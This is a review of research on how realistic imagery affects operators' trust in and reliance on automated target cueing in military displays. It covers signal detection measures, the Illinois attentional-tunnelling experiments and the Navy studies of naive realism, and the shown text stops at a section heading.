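# Realistic imagery and over-reliance on automated target cueing

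## Target cues, trust and the different meanings of realism

Target cueing is the use of software to mark where a target probably is in a picture. The mark may be an arrow, a box or a reticle (the aiming mark of a gun sight), and the picture may be a video feed, a radar image or a soldier's own view through a headset. Aided target recognition is a related term for software that detects or classifies possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. Soldiers already rely on image processing to identify targets, according to *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), and they increasingly do so through augmented reality, which lays computer imagery over the user's view of the real world. The software is sometimes wrong, and people sometimes follow it when it is. Some psychologists suspect that people follow cues too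 readily when the scene looks real, and less readily when the image is degraded.

A drone operator is watching video of farmland when the software draws a box around a truck under netting at the edge of a wood. The operator looks inside the box, makes out the line of a cab and reports a vehicle. Boxing a hay bale would have been a false alarm, and failing to box the truck would have been a miss. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) defines the two errors this way for warning systems generally, and adds that false alarms are more noticeable than misses because a signal accompanies them.

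Lowering the threshold at which the software draws a box reduces misses but increases false alarms. Cue reliability, the share of cues that are correct, does not count misses. If the software draws ten boxes in an area with eighteen trucks, and nine of the boxes are on trucks, cue reliability is 90% even though half the trucks have no box. The mix of errors can matter as much as their number. Sanchez describes a simulation of unmanned flight by Dixon and Wickens in which an alarm for system failures was 67% reliable. When all its errors were false alarms, participants caught fewer failures than people who had no alarm, apparently because they had begun to ignore the alarm.

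### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid's output determine one's decision, in whole or in part. Compliance is reliance in which a person acts on the aid's signal, for instance by reporting a target because a box has appeared.

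Studies use the terms "compliance" and "reliance" differently, which makes the literature harder to compare. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) follows Meyer's definitions, in which compliance is answering "target present" when the aid indicates a target and reliance is answering "target absent" when it indicates none. Sanchez objects that Meyer's scheme leaves out people who neither agree nor disagree with the aid but check for themselves, which he counts as non-reliance.

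Operators can trust automation without relying on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, and trust helps to shape an intention to rely, but operators act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the software and have no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In experiments by Lee and Moray, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tended to favour manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to favour the automatic controller. Similarly, in a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A picture could therefore change reliance without changing trust, just by making operators more or less confident in their own ability to spot targets.

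Over-reliance means relying on an aid more than its accuracy, compared with the person's own, justifies. Occasionally following a wrong cue does not establish over-reliance, because relying on an imperfect aid can be the right policy and still produce some wrong outcomes. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite failure is disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

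Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. An operator who expects nine boxes in ten to be right, when only six are, overtrusts the software. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if the operator trusts two versions of the software about equally when one is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, even if the average level of trust is reasonable. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or time. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the software on tanks in the open and doubts it on trucks under trees. With high temporal specificity, trust drops at dusk, when the software gets worse, and recovers in the morning.

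Temporal specificity makes the experiments on image quality harder to interpret. Haze that degrades the operator's picture may well degrade the software's input too. If so, someone who trusts the boxes less in haze is responding to a real drop in the aid's capability, not being misled by appearances. To show that appearance alone influences people, an experimenter has to change the picture while holding the aid's accuracy fixed.

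### How appearance could affect trust

Lee and See describe three routes by which information about an aid turns into trust. On the analytic route, people use the aid's record and what they know of its mechanism to judge how well it is likely to perform. This is demanding, and people seldom do it in full. The analogical route takes less effort, because people base their trust on the aid's category or reputation. Lee and See cite work in which false alarms slowed people's responses to alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled this effect.

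In the affective route, trust depends on feeling. Lee and See regard this route as central, and hold that feeling influences reasoning about an aid more than reasoning influences feeling. It is also the most obvious way for a display's appearance to affect trust, because people can respond to surface features that have no clear link to what a system can do. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on a "real world feel", which photographs of the organisation and a listed street address helped to create. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one.

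Lee and See extend the pattern from websites to target detection, citing an experiment by Yeh and Wickens as showing that image realism raised both trust and reliance on cues. The website evidence is fairly weak support for this extension. A visitor to an unfamiliar site has little besides its appearance to judge it by, whereas an operator who has seen the system mark several hay bales as targets has direct evidence that its cues can be wrong. Even on websites the effect has exceptions, since some users see added photographs as manipulation.

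### Measuring what people do

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, from a single question after each picture to a questionnaire of a dozen items. They often analyze decisions with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from non-targets) from response bias (how readily the person says "target").

The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of target-present trials on which the person says "target". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of target-absent trials on which the person says the same. These are the person's hits and false alarms; the software has its own. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

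d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.8413) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell targets from non-targets, and a larger d′ means that they can tell them apart better. The value of c is negative when the person leans towards answering "target" and positive when they lean towards "no target".

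In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked case, H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085, which give z-scores of 1.50 and −0.50. So d′ = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00, and c = −½(1.50 − 0.50) = −0.50. Someone with these rates discriminates well and says "target" readily. A more cautious operator with H = 0.8413 and F = 0.1587 also has a d′ of 2.00, but a c of 0. If the only effect of a box on the screen were to change the cautious operator's rates to those in the first case, hits would rise by nine percentage points. A researcher who looked only at hits would call the software a success, even though false alarms would rise by fifteen points and the operator would be no better at telling a truck from a bale.

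The formulas assume that the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two normal curves of equal spread. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot test that assumption, and if it is wrong, d′ changes with response bias. In a small experiment, a participant may also find every target, which makes H equal to 1 and its z-score infinite. The common correction replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, so ten hits on ten targets give an H of 0.95. With few trials, some of the reported sensitivity therefore depends on the correction.

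Neither d′ nor c measures reliance. An operator who blindly copies an accurate aid will have a high d′. Researchers can learn more from the trials on which the aid is wrong, by counting how often people agree with the false cue. That count needs a baseline, because an unaided person may make the same mistake as the software, such as taking a hay bale for a target, especially in a bad picture. The best baseline is how often people make those errors on the same pictures without cues.

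Another measure is whether people detect targets that the software has left unmarked. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, a pattern known as attentional tunnelling. Sanchez measured checking directly by counting spacebar presses in a simulated farm vehicle.

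### Three things called realism

The word "realism" covers at least three properties of a display, and experimenters have varied different ones under similar names.

One meaning of realism is scene detail, or how much texture, vegetation, relief and depth the scene shows, and so how closely it resembles direct sight. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, varied realism in this sense by having sixteen military personnel search for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at two levels of detail.

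Another is the quality of the evidence, or how much the image helps a viewer judge whether a target is really there. Spain varied this by distorting simulated synthetic aperture radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from a moving platform, and the result looks little like what a person would see by eye. A clean radar image can therefore be unrealistic and still contain good evidence. Someone looking for a truck can also have less evidence to go on in a very realistic computer-generated forest than on a bare plain.

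Realism can also refer to whether the cue itself, such as a box or arrow, has the right brightness and depth to look like part of the scene rather than float on top of it. Bruder, Browne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual Factors Influencing Trust and Reliance with Augmented Reality Systems* that the imagery of current headsets often fails to match how people see the real world, which can make a system less believable to its users. In these headsets, a cue may look unrealistic even though the scene behind it is the real world.

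These properties are hard to vary one at a time. Adding trees to a simulated landscape makes it more lifelike, but the trees can also hide the truck. Blurring a photograph makes it less lifelike and also removes detail that observers could use to identify the target.

### Rival predictions

If appearance works through credibility, people should trust cues more when they are drawn on a realistic picture, however accurate the cues are. Smallman and St. John's *Naive Realism* (2005) partly supports this, arguing that people have misplaced faith in realistic displays. It attributes this faith to a folk theory that vision simply reproduces the world on an inner screen, which makes perception seem easy, accurate and complete. Faith in the picture need not extend to the cues, however, because a camera or graphics program makes the picture and separate software places the cues. An operator's trust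 in the picture would have to spill over to the cues, which in Lee and See's terms is a lack of functional specificity. They report evidence that people can avoid this. In several experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those operators could observe a fault, and spillover from an attractive picture may be harder to notice.

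The opposite prediction is that people should depend on cues less as the picture improves, because they can check the cues for themselves. A drone operator with a clear picture can look inside the box and see a bale, but when the picture is poor, the operator has only the aid's recommendation to go on, as Spain says of raw data that are too hard to interpret. Clear pictures also expose the aid's mistakes, and Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that errors on tasks people find easy damage trust more than errors on hard ones. Maltz and Shinar made target detection harder by lowering image quality, and found that cues helped on the hard pictures and hurt on the easy ones. Spain suggests that participants saw the errors in the easy pictures, lost trust and stopped using a good aid. Maltz and Shinar attribute the harm to added workload, but they did not measure trust, so it is not possible to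 tell from their data which explanation is right.

A third possibility is that added detail hides targets. A truck is harder to see in a textured wood than against a smooth green surface, so people searching the more realistic scene need the cue more and rely on it more. Reliance would then rise with realism, just as in the credibility effect, even if nobody found the aid more believable. This clutter argument and the checking argument both rest on the premise that people rely on an aid more when they can see less for themselves. They lead to opposite predictions only because "realism" means scene detail in the first and usable evidence in the second.

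Researchers could distinguish these accounts by measuring trust and how well people detect targets without cues. If realism raises trust and agreement with wrong cues while unaided detection stays the same, credibility is the better explanation. If agreement with wrong cues rises only where unaided detection has fallen, search difficulty may be enough to explain it.

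## The Illinois experiments: varying realism and cue reliability together

Lee and See's claim that realism raises trust and reliance goes back to research at the University of Illinois, where Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens studied target cueing around 2000. Their realism experiment followed an earlier one with a similar task, which the US Army funded. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) examined how the symbols in a helmet-mounted display affect a soldier's search of the ground beyond it. They measured what people miss when a cue draws their attention elsewhere, but they did not vary realism.

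Earlier evidence had already raised concern that people using helmet-mounted and head-up displays could miss important objects. Yeh and colleagues recount an ambush exercise from the Army's trials of helmet displays in which a squad failed to see a target that appeared many times. The soldiers had been so confident in their view of the kill zone through the displays that they positioned themselves farther from it. In two studies of landing with a head-up display, which superimposes flight data on the pilot's forward view, pilots failed to notice an aircraft on the runway.

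### What a correct cue can cost

The 1998 experiment had sixteen participants, of whom eight were students or staff at the university and eight were Army personnel, most of whom worked with the officer training corps. Each participant sat in the middle of a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls, wearing glasses that simulated a headset by adding green symbols to part of the view. The terrain held a tank, a soldier or a land mine, and participants did not know which to look for. On one trial in ten there was also a nuclear device, always within 15° of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters gave the device more contrast with the ground than the other targets had, and told participants that reporting it took priority.

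For every tank and half the mines, an arrow on the display pointed towards the target and turned into a reticle once the target was in view. Soldiers, nuclear devices and the remaining mines had no cue. All the cues were correct. Participants pressed a button when they found a target, then reported its compass bearing and, for a tank or soldier, whether it was friendly or hostile. While searching, they also had to watch a bar on the display and press another button whenever it passed a marker.

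Participants detected 98% of the tanks and soldiers. They detected a nuclear device 72% of the time when it stood near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it stood near a cued tank (p = 0.002). Yeh and colleagues also give an overall rate of 67% for the devices, which is consistent with the other two figures only if about three-quarters of the devices stood near soldiers.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the drop from 98% to 72% to expectancy, meaning that people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, even when those things are conspicuous and important. The drop is not attentional tunnelling, because those trials had no cue to draw attention away from the device. The evidence for tunnelling is the further drop of 19 percentage points when the neighbouring target had a cue. Participants following an arrow to a tank were more likely to overlook a more visible object close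 by, even though they had been told to report that object first.

The cues mainly helped participants find targets faster. Mines allow the fairest comparison because they appeared both with and without cues. Participants found cued mines much faster but not significantly more accurately (p = 0.17), and accuracy was above 90% either way. Participants had as long as they needed, which left little room for cues to improve accuracy. Cues might help a soldier with only a few seconds to search more.

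Head movements help to explain how the cues worked. Without a cue, participants tended to search clockwise, turning from the centre wall to the right and searching the left wall last, so they were slower to find targets on the left. With a cue, they were no longer slower to find mines there. The arrow had replaced their own search routine, as a cue is meant to, but that routine had also given them a chance of finding something they were not expecting.

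The 19-point difference may not come from cueing alone, because the experimenters cued every tank and no soldiers. The comparison is therefore also between devices near tanks and devices near soldiers. Yeh and colleagues chose not to compare detection of the tanks and soldiers themselves because the two look different, but the same objection applies to the devices beside them. A tank might hold a person's attention better than a soldier does, even without an arrow. The experimenters could have removed this problem by placing some devices next to cued and uncued mines, but no device appeared with a mine.

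Participants could also report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank first had no chance to find the device afterwards. Because cues made people find tanks sooner, some of the misses may reflect a shorter search rather than a narrower one. The placement of the devices suggests that this is not the full explanation, because the experimenters chose positions that a participant's view was likely to cross on the way to the tank. When people did detect a device near a cued tank, they did so slightly faster than they detected the tanks, so they seem to have either noticed the device on the way or missed it.

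Yeh and colleagues also varied whether the symbols seemed to belong to the scene, which is close to the third meaning of realism in the previous section. Half the participants used a world-referenced display, in which the reticle lay over the target and moved with it as the person's head turned. For the others, the reticle stayed in a fixed place on the display and showed only that the target was somewhere in view. Participants with the world-referenced display detected 17% more of the nuclear devices, according to the report's discussion, but the evidence is weak. The overall effect of the display was not significant (p = 0.40), and the advantage reached borderline significance (p = 0.05) only for devices near soldiers.

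The world-referenced display also made participants less accurate at telling friend from enemy. The reticle does not seem to explain this by covering details they needed, because the same pattern appeared for soldiers, who had no reticle over them. Yeh and colleagues did not explain the effect. The experiment also did not show that a display that blends into the scene makes people more credulous, since participants detected uncued targets slightly better with the blended symbols.

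Researchers disagree about why tunnelling happens. McCann and Foyle suggested that the visual system groups symbols separately from the scene, because they differ in colour or motion, and has trouble processing both groups at once. Larish and Wickens thought attention might narrow generally under high workload. Foyle, Sanford and McCann pointed to the effort of switching between symbols that are fixed relative to the viewer and objects that are fixed in the world. None of these explanations requires a person to trust the cue too much. This matters for the realism question because a missed target may reflect a limit of attention, even though it is often taken as a sign of misplaced trust.

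*Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) reports two experiments on how expectancy and world-referencing change the effects of cues. The 1998 experiment included no wrong cues, so it could not show whether people obey them. Yeh and colleagues recognised this, and said the benefits of cueing depend heavily on how reliable the automation is.

### Adding scene detail and wrong cues

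The realism experiment by Yeh and Wickens filled that gap by making cues either 100% or 75% reliable. While searching the plainer or more detailed terrain, participants also did a terrain association task, in which they worked out a position by matching features of the ground to a map. Some targets had cues, and others were unexpected.

Half the participants steered through the terrain, while the other half watched a route that someone else had steered. Yeh and Wickens could therefore test whether being in control makes a display more convincing. Each watcher saw the same route as the person who had steered it, so a difference between the two groups would be hard to attribute to differences in what they saw.

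Attentional tunnelling appeared again, and its size depended on how reliable the cues were. When a quarter of the cues were wrong, participants gained less from cueing but detected more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object. This suggests that people who had been misled started to look around more. If so, they adjusted their reliance on the aid in the right direction. Whether they adjusted it by the right amount depends on how serious it is to miss each kind of target.

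The three accounts differ on the effect of realism. In the 2000 conference paper, Yeh and Wickens state that neither realism nor interactivity directly influenced trust in the display. Yeh repeats this in her dissertation of the same year and explains that the effects of greater realism came from targets being less visible in the more detailed scene. She attributes the effects of interactivity to the extra demands of steering, which changed how people performed when cues were unreliable. But in a 2001 journal article, Yeh and Wickens describe the more realistic imagery as "compelling" and conclude that it increased reliance on cues when the cues were reliable.

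The conference paper, the dissertation and the journal article very likely report one experiment, though their abstracts do not establish this. The abstracts of the conference paper and the dissertation contain the same sentence about realism, interactivity and trust. The conference paper and the journal article both describe sixteen military personnel, two levels of realism and cues that were 100% or 75% reliable, and both report that tunnelling shrank when cues were less reliable. However, the journal article's abstract describes the participants as piloting an unmanned aircraft and does not mention a group that only watched. That may be a simplification, since the abstract does not mention interactivity at all.

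The abstracts also contain no detection rates, false-alarm rates or trust ratings for the two levels of scene detail. The direction of the effect on reliance is clear from them, but not its size or the measure on which it appeared.

### Why the accounts might differ

The conclusions are compatible if the detailed scene increased reliance without increasing trust. It could have done so by making the targets harder to find.

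A hypothetical example shows how this could look like an effect of realism. Suppose people find 90% of targets without cues and 98% with them in a plain scene, but 70% and 96% in a detailed one. Cues then improve detection by 8 percentage points in the plain scene and 26 in the detailed one. A researcher who measured reliance by this improvement would conclude that realism had more than tripled reliance. But no one in the example trusts the cues more. The improvement is larger because people find far fewer targets without cues in the detailed scene, while detection with cues hardly changes.

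Clutter could also produce something that looks like tunnelling. Yeh and colleagues' 1998 report describes an experiment in which Rohaly and Karsh asked people to do a task in the centre of a display and then judge which way a tank in the periphery was facing. High clutter shrank the area from which people could take in information at a glance from 30° to 10° or less. In the 1998 Illinois experiment, the nuclear device could be as much as 15° from the tank or soldier. A person looking at a cued tank might see an object at that distance without moving their eyes in a plain scene, but not in a cluttered one. They would then miss more unexpected targets in the cluttered scene even if they relied on the cue equally in both.

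Experimenters can reduce this problem by adjusting the targets. In 1998, Yeh and colleagues varied each target's brightness with its location to keep its contrast with the terrain about the same. Equal contrast would not have been enough in the realism experiment, though, because texture and vegetation can break up a target's outline without changing its average contrast. It would be better to adjust the targets until people without cues found them equally often at both levels of detail. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to lower visibility, so the targets in her experiment were evidently not equally easy to find at both levels.

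Trained soldiers might also search detailed terrain differently. Some military participants in 1998 looked first where an enemy would be likely to take cover, such as the ground in front of hills. This did not help them, because the experimenters had not placed the targets tactically, and the civilians found cued targets faster. More detailed terrain could encourage soldiers to search this way more, which would make unaided search worse if the targets were again not placed tactically. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the realism experiment, but it is another way realism could make cues more useful without making them more believable.

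Part of the difference may be statistical. The lack of a direct effect on trust probably means that trust was similar when averaged across the other conditions, whereas reliance increased only with reliable cues. Averaging can hide an effect that occurs in only one condition. For example, if realism increased reliance by ten points with perfect cues but not at all with 75% reliable ones, the average increase would be five points, which could easily go undetected in a small experiment.

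The experiment was also small, with sixteen participants. If each participant saw both levels of detail, a standard power calculation shows that the average change had to be at least about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the individual changes for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A comparison between eight people who steered and eight who watched would need a difference of about one and a half standard deviations for the same chance. The finding that realism did not directly influence trust is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

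Small samples are also a problem for the positive result. An analysis of realism, reliability and interactivity tests seven effects on each measure: one for each factor alone, one for each pair, and one for all three together. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one reached the usual 5% threshold. The increase in reliance may still be real, but an effect that depends on a particular combination of realism and reliability needs replication before designers build on it.

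### Whether the participants over-relied

Even if the increase in reliance was real, it does not show that people relied on the cues too much. Yeh and Wickens report it for cues that were always correct, so a participant who went straight to every cued target was using the aid well. Relying on the cues could still lead participants to miss targets that had no cue or to follow cues that were wrong.

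Missed targets are evidence of a harmful effect of realism only if cues make people miss more of them in the realistic scene than in the plain one. The cost of tunnelling can be written as

T = U − C

where U is the share of unexpected targets that people detect near an uncued object, and C is the share they detect near a cued object. In the 1998 experiment, T was 72% − 53%, or 19 percentage points. If added detail only makes targets harder to see, U and C should both fall, and T may stay much the same. If realism also makes people depend on the cue at the expense of everything else, C should fall by more than U, and T should grow. Even that test is imperfect, because clutter could affect a person concentrating on one spot more than a person scanning the whole scene. In their abstracts, Yeh and Wickens report that T depended on reliability and do not report that it depended on realism.

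Wrong cues are a more direct test, and later headset studies have used them. But even here, following a cue more often in a realistic scene may be reasonable. Suppose that 75% of cues are correct, so that before a soldier looks at the cued spot the odds are 3 to 1 that it holds a target. In a plain scene, the soldier can make out a target 90% of the time when one is there, and mistakenly thinks there is one 10% of the time when it is not. If the soldier looks and sees nothing, the odds become

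3 × (0.10 / 0.90) = 1/3

which is a 25% chance of a target. The soldier should reject the cue, assuming that misses and false alarms are equally costly.

Now suppose that in a detailed scene the soldier makes out a real target only 60% of the time and imagines one 20% of the time. Seeing nothing is now much weaker evidence that nothing is there, and the odds become

3 × (0.40 / 0.80) = 1.5

which is a 60% chance of a target. The soldier should accept the same cue. This policy leads to more errors on the trials where the cue is wrong, but it is still the best one available. To show over-reliance, a researcher would have to find that people followed wrong cues more often than their reduced ability to see could justify.

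This calculation is a problem for the view that visibility explains everything. If a cue is always right and the soldier knows it, they should accept it regardless of what they can see. Scene detail should therefore change people's decisions most when cues are sometimes wrong. Yeh and Wickens reported the opposite pattern, in which the detailed scene increased reliance when cues were reliable. One possible explanation is that reliance in their experiment meant the improvement in detection that cues produced, as in the example of the 8 and 26 points, and not the readiness to accept a doubtful cue. Another is that participants who had seen wrong cues became too suspicious to rely on them more in the detailed scene. Either way, the pattern is little evidence that realistic imagery makes people follow bad cues, because the reported increase was in following good ones.

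Later citations tend to omit these qualifications. The journal article's abstract supports Lee and See's claim about reliance, but only when the cues were reliable. The conference paper and dissertation contradict their claim about trust, unless the effect was indirect. Monfort and colleagues cite the article for their remark about soldiers' reliance on image processing, but a simulator experiment with sixteen people can show only how soldiers respond to cues, not how much they depend on them in the field. Tunnelling is a better reason to cite this work, because Yeh and her co-authors found it in both 1998 and 2000.

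### Clutter from the display itself

After the realism experiment, which added detail to the landscape, Yeh and Wickens worked with Merlo and Brandenburg to examine clutter from the display. A headset saves the user from looking down at a separate screen, but anything it shows can cover part of the scene. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one in two experiments. A later journal article, *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), appears to report the same experiments. Participants looked for targets hidden in terrain, identified them and gave their bearings, while also monitoring information on the display.

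The experimenters varied how precisely the cue marked the target's location. Unlike the wrong cues in the realism experiment, an imprecise cue still leads the person to roughly the right area, where they have to search for the target. When the display showed little besides the cue, participants found cued targets better with the headset than with the handheld display, however precise the cue was. The benefit of not having to look down outweighed the harm of symbols blocking the view. The headset gave no advantage for targets without a cue.

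The second experiment used a display full of information and varied the precision of the cues more widely. The headset did worse in this experiment. Information irrelevant to the task interfered with target detection, and the interference increased with the amount of data participants had to inspect. A headset can therefore make targets harder to find even when the scene behind it stays the same. A study that compares sparse and rich overlays has the same problem as one that compares plain and detailed terrain, which is that people may need the cue more because they can see less.

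## The Navy studies: why people prefer realistic displays that serve them worse

Hidden targets and narrowed attention could explain most of the Illinois results, even if the realistic scenery misled no one. The fullest argument that realistic images do mislead people comes from research for the US Navy on displays that show commanders where ships and aircraft are. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, psychologists at a San Diego research company, repeatedly found that people preferred realistic versions of these displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. In *Naive Realism*, they attribute this mismatch to mistaken beliefs about eyesight.

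### Three mistaken beliefs about seeing

Smallman and St. John argue that people take seeing to be easy, accurate and complete. It feels easy because people are unaware of the work their brains are doing. Even Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, underestimated that work. In 1967 he gave an undergraduate the summer project of programming a computer to see, and the student failed.

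Seeing also feels accurate, although a picture rarely has enough information to determine what the scene is. A patch that shades from light at the top to dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Viewers unconsciously assume that light comes from above, so they see a bump, and turning the picture upside down makes it look like a dent.

The belief that we see everything in front of us is the easiest to disprove. In an experiment by Simons and Levin, a researcher was asking a pedestrian for directions when two men carrying a door walked between them, and a different person took the researcher's place behind the door. Most of the pedestrians did not notice. Participants in laboratory versions greatly overestimate how many such changes they will detect.

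A designer who shares these beliefs will think that a display only has to show a lifelike scene for users to understand it. The designers of one prototype for naval air defence argued that realistic views "minimize interpretive effort". Faster graphics make such displays easier to build, and users' enthusiasm for them encourages designers to build more.

The facts about perception are well established, but the theory also claims that these beliefs are why people want realism. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that users may have another reason, the fear that a designer who simplifies the scene will leave out something they need. Someone with that fear could still know that eyesight is fallible, so people's predictions of their own performance are better evidence for the theory than their preferences are.

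### Realistic icons and military symbols

In *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons* (2001), Smallman, Oonk and colleagues compared miniature models of ships and aircraft with flat military symbols, such as a framed letter B for a bomber. They assigned 32 students to four groups of eight. Each group saw either the models or the symbols, on either a map viewed from directly above or a perspective view from 45°. The display held 48 ships and aircraft, and on each trial participants had to find six that shared a property, such as six fighters or six aircraft heading north.

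Participants made about thirteen times as many errors with icons as with symbols when they searched for a type of ship or aircraft. In the perspective view, the error rate with icons was over 20%. Icons also slowed the search, but only in the perspective view. The main problem is that real aircraft look alike, so accurate icons of them do too, whereas a designer can make symbols as different as necessary.

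Results for heading depended even more on the view. On the flat map, participants found aircraft with a given heading about five seconds faster with icons, because the whole icon pointed the way the aircraft was going. In the perspective view, they were about eleven seconds slower with icons, and more than 36% of their selections were wrong, compared with an average of about 2% in the other three conditions. A level aircraft heading northeast looked like one climbing towards the east, because the icon's shape had to convey the aircraft's type, heading and tilt.

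Unexpectedly, participants found aircraft of a given speed about five seconds faster with icons, even though both formats showed speed with a line of the same length. Smallman, Oonk and colleagues suspected that icons made it easier to tell aircraft from ships, but a second experiment did not support this. *Naive Realism* presents the icon research mainly through the identification results, which makes the evidence against realism look more consistent than it is.

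The second experiment, with 32 other students, also explained an earlier result that had favoured realism. Baumann, Blanksteen and Dennehy had found that people located descending aircraft faster with icons in a perspective view than with symbols on a flat map. But users of the flat map had to select each symbol to read its rate of climb or descent, while the tilt of the icons was always visible. Smallman, Oonk and colleagues found that selecting aircraft added nearly twelve seconds to a search. When both displays showed the information in the same way, participants were about four seconds faster with symbols on the flat map.

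In a study of memory, too, the realistic display's advantage did not come from realism itself. For *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays*, three groups of 13 people watched a nine-minute air defence scenario, which the experimenters stopped every 30 seconds to test their memory. Smallman, Oonk and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same experiment, say that people with the realistic perspective display remembered more only about properties, such as altitude, that users of the flat display could see only by selecting a symbol.

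Navy users had praised the realistic icons, and according to *Naive Realism*, people rated them as preferable and likely to help. The search experiments report no such ratings, so although they show that icons can make identification worse, they don't show that the people who made the most errors were the most confident in the icons.

### Misjudged distances

Perspective views also mislead people about distance, for a reason that follows from their geometry. On flat ground seen at a shallow angle, an object's width in the picture shrinks roughly in proportion to its distance d, while a stretch of ground running away from the viewer shrinks roughly with the square of the distance:

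width in picture ∝ 1/d

depth in picture ∝ 1/d²

If two trucks are 100 metres apart, one behind the other, moving the pair from one kilometre away to two makes each truck look half as wide in the picture but makes the gap between them about a quarter as long. A viewer who assumes that depth shrinks at the same rate as width will correct only for a halving, and will judge the gap at two kilometres to be about 50 metres.

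Smallman, St. John and Cowen tested for this error in *Use and Misuse of Linear Perspective in the Perceptual Reconstruction* (2002). Participants matched the lengths of ten posts, scattered across a scene and pointing in different directions, to a reference post. The viewing angle varied from directly overhead to 22.5°. *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control* (2002), their review of the Navy programme, reports that participants allowed too little for the shrinking of depth and too much for the shrinking of height. They matched both width and depth correctly only in the overhead view.

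The error is common. *Naive Realism* cites a study by Smallman, Manes and Cowen in which 71% of drawings by a large sample of psychology students showed it. Smallman and St. John think it goes unnoticed because people judge distances accurately within arm's reach, where their own movements constantly correct them. They get no such correction when they look at a display of distant objects.

A drawing with the wrong proportions shows that the student misunderstands perspective, but not how much the student would rely on the drawing. Distance errors are also only indirectly relevant to target cues. They could matter when an operator uses an object's apparent distance to judge whether it is big enough to be a truck.

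### Instant replay and a list of changes

The Navy research closest to automated cueing is the work on CHEX (Change History EXplicit), software that detects important changes on a display of aircraft and lists them in a table beside the map. *Naive Realism* reports that in the first study, response times improved by as much as 80% with CHEX and misses fell to zero. Participants had overestimated their ability to spot changes unaided and underestimated how much the tool would help.

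In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared CHEX with instant replay, which many users and even human-factors professionals had expected to be useful. Replay is realistic in that it shows events in the order they happened. The 35 participants, some of whom came from the researchers' own company, watched about 50 aircraft in each of three 15-minute scenarios. They had to report significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

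One group had only the current map. Another could replay everything since the start of the last interruption at twenty times normal speed, and a third had CHEX. The average times to report a change, not counting time when the screen was blank, were:

| Tool | Change seen live | Change during an interruption |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Instant replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
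| CHEX | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Overall, participants with CHEX responded 57% faster than those with no tool, and they missed no changes. Participants with replay were slower than those with no tool, at least in an analysis that separated the easiest changes from the rest. *Naive Realism* explains that they missed new changes while watching old ones. However, St. John and colleagues do not report significantly more misses with replay than with no tool, so the evidence that replay was "worse than nothing" is about speed.

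Participants kept using replay anyway, an average of 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, or about twice a minute. St. John and colleagues interpret this as naive faith in the tool. These counts are stronger evidence than a preference rating because they record what people did. But each person had only one tool and could not compare their results with anyone else's. Participants may also have reasoned that a replay was bound to show them something.

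Comparing replay with CHEX does not isolate the effect of realism, because CHEX found the changes for its users, while replay users had to find them themselves. Two other groups allow a fairer comparison, since both had software that marked changed aircraft with red triangles. One group saw the triangles only during a replay, while the other had no replay and saw them on the live map. The group without replay missed fewer changes but made more errors about what had changed, apparently because participants were guessing. Replay therefore led people to miss more changes even when software marked them, but it also seems to have given them some information that the live map lacked.

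The advantage of CHEX may also depend on the task. In a later air-warfare simulation, where noticing changes was only one part of defending the ship, CHEX made operators more likely to miss things. A table beside the map can draw attention from the map, much as the arrow in the Illinois experiments drew attention from targets it did not mark.

### Tasks in which realism helps

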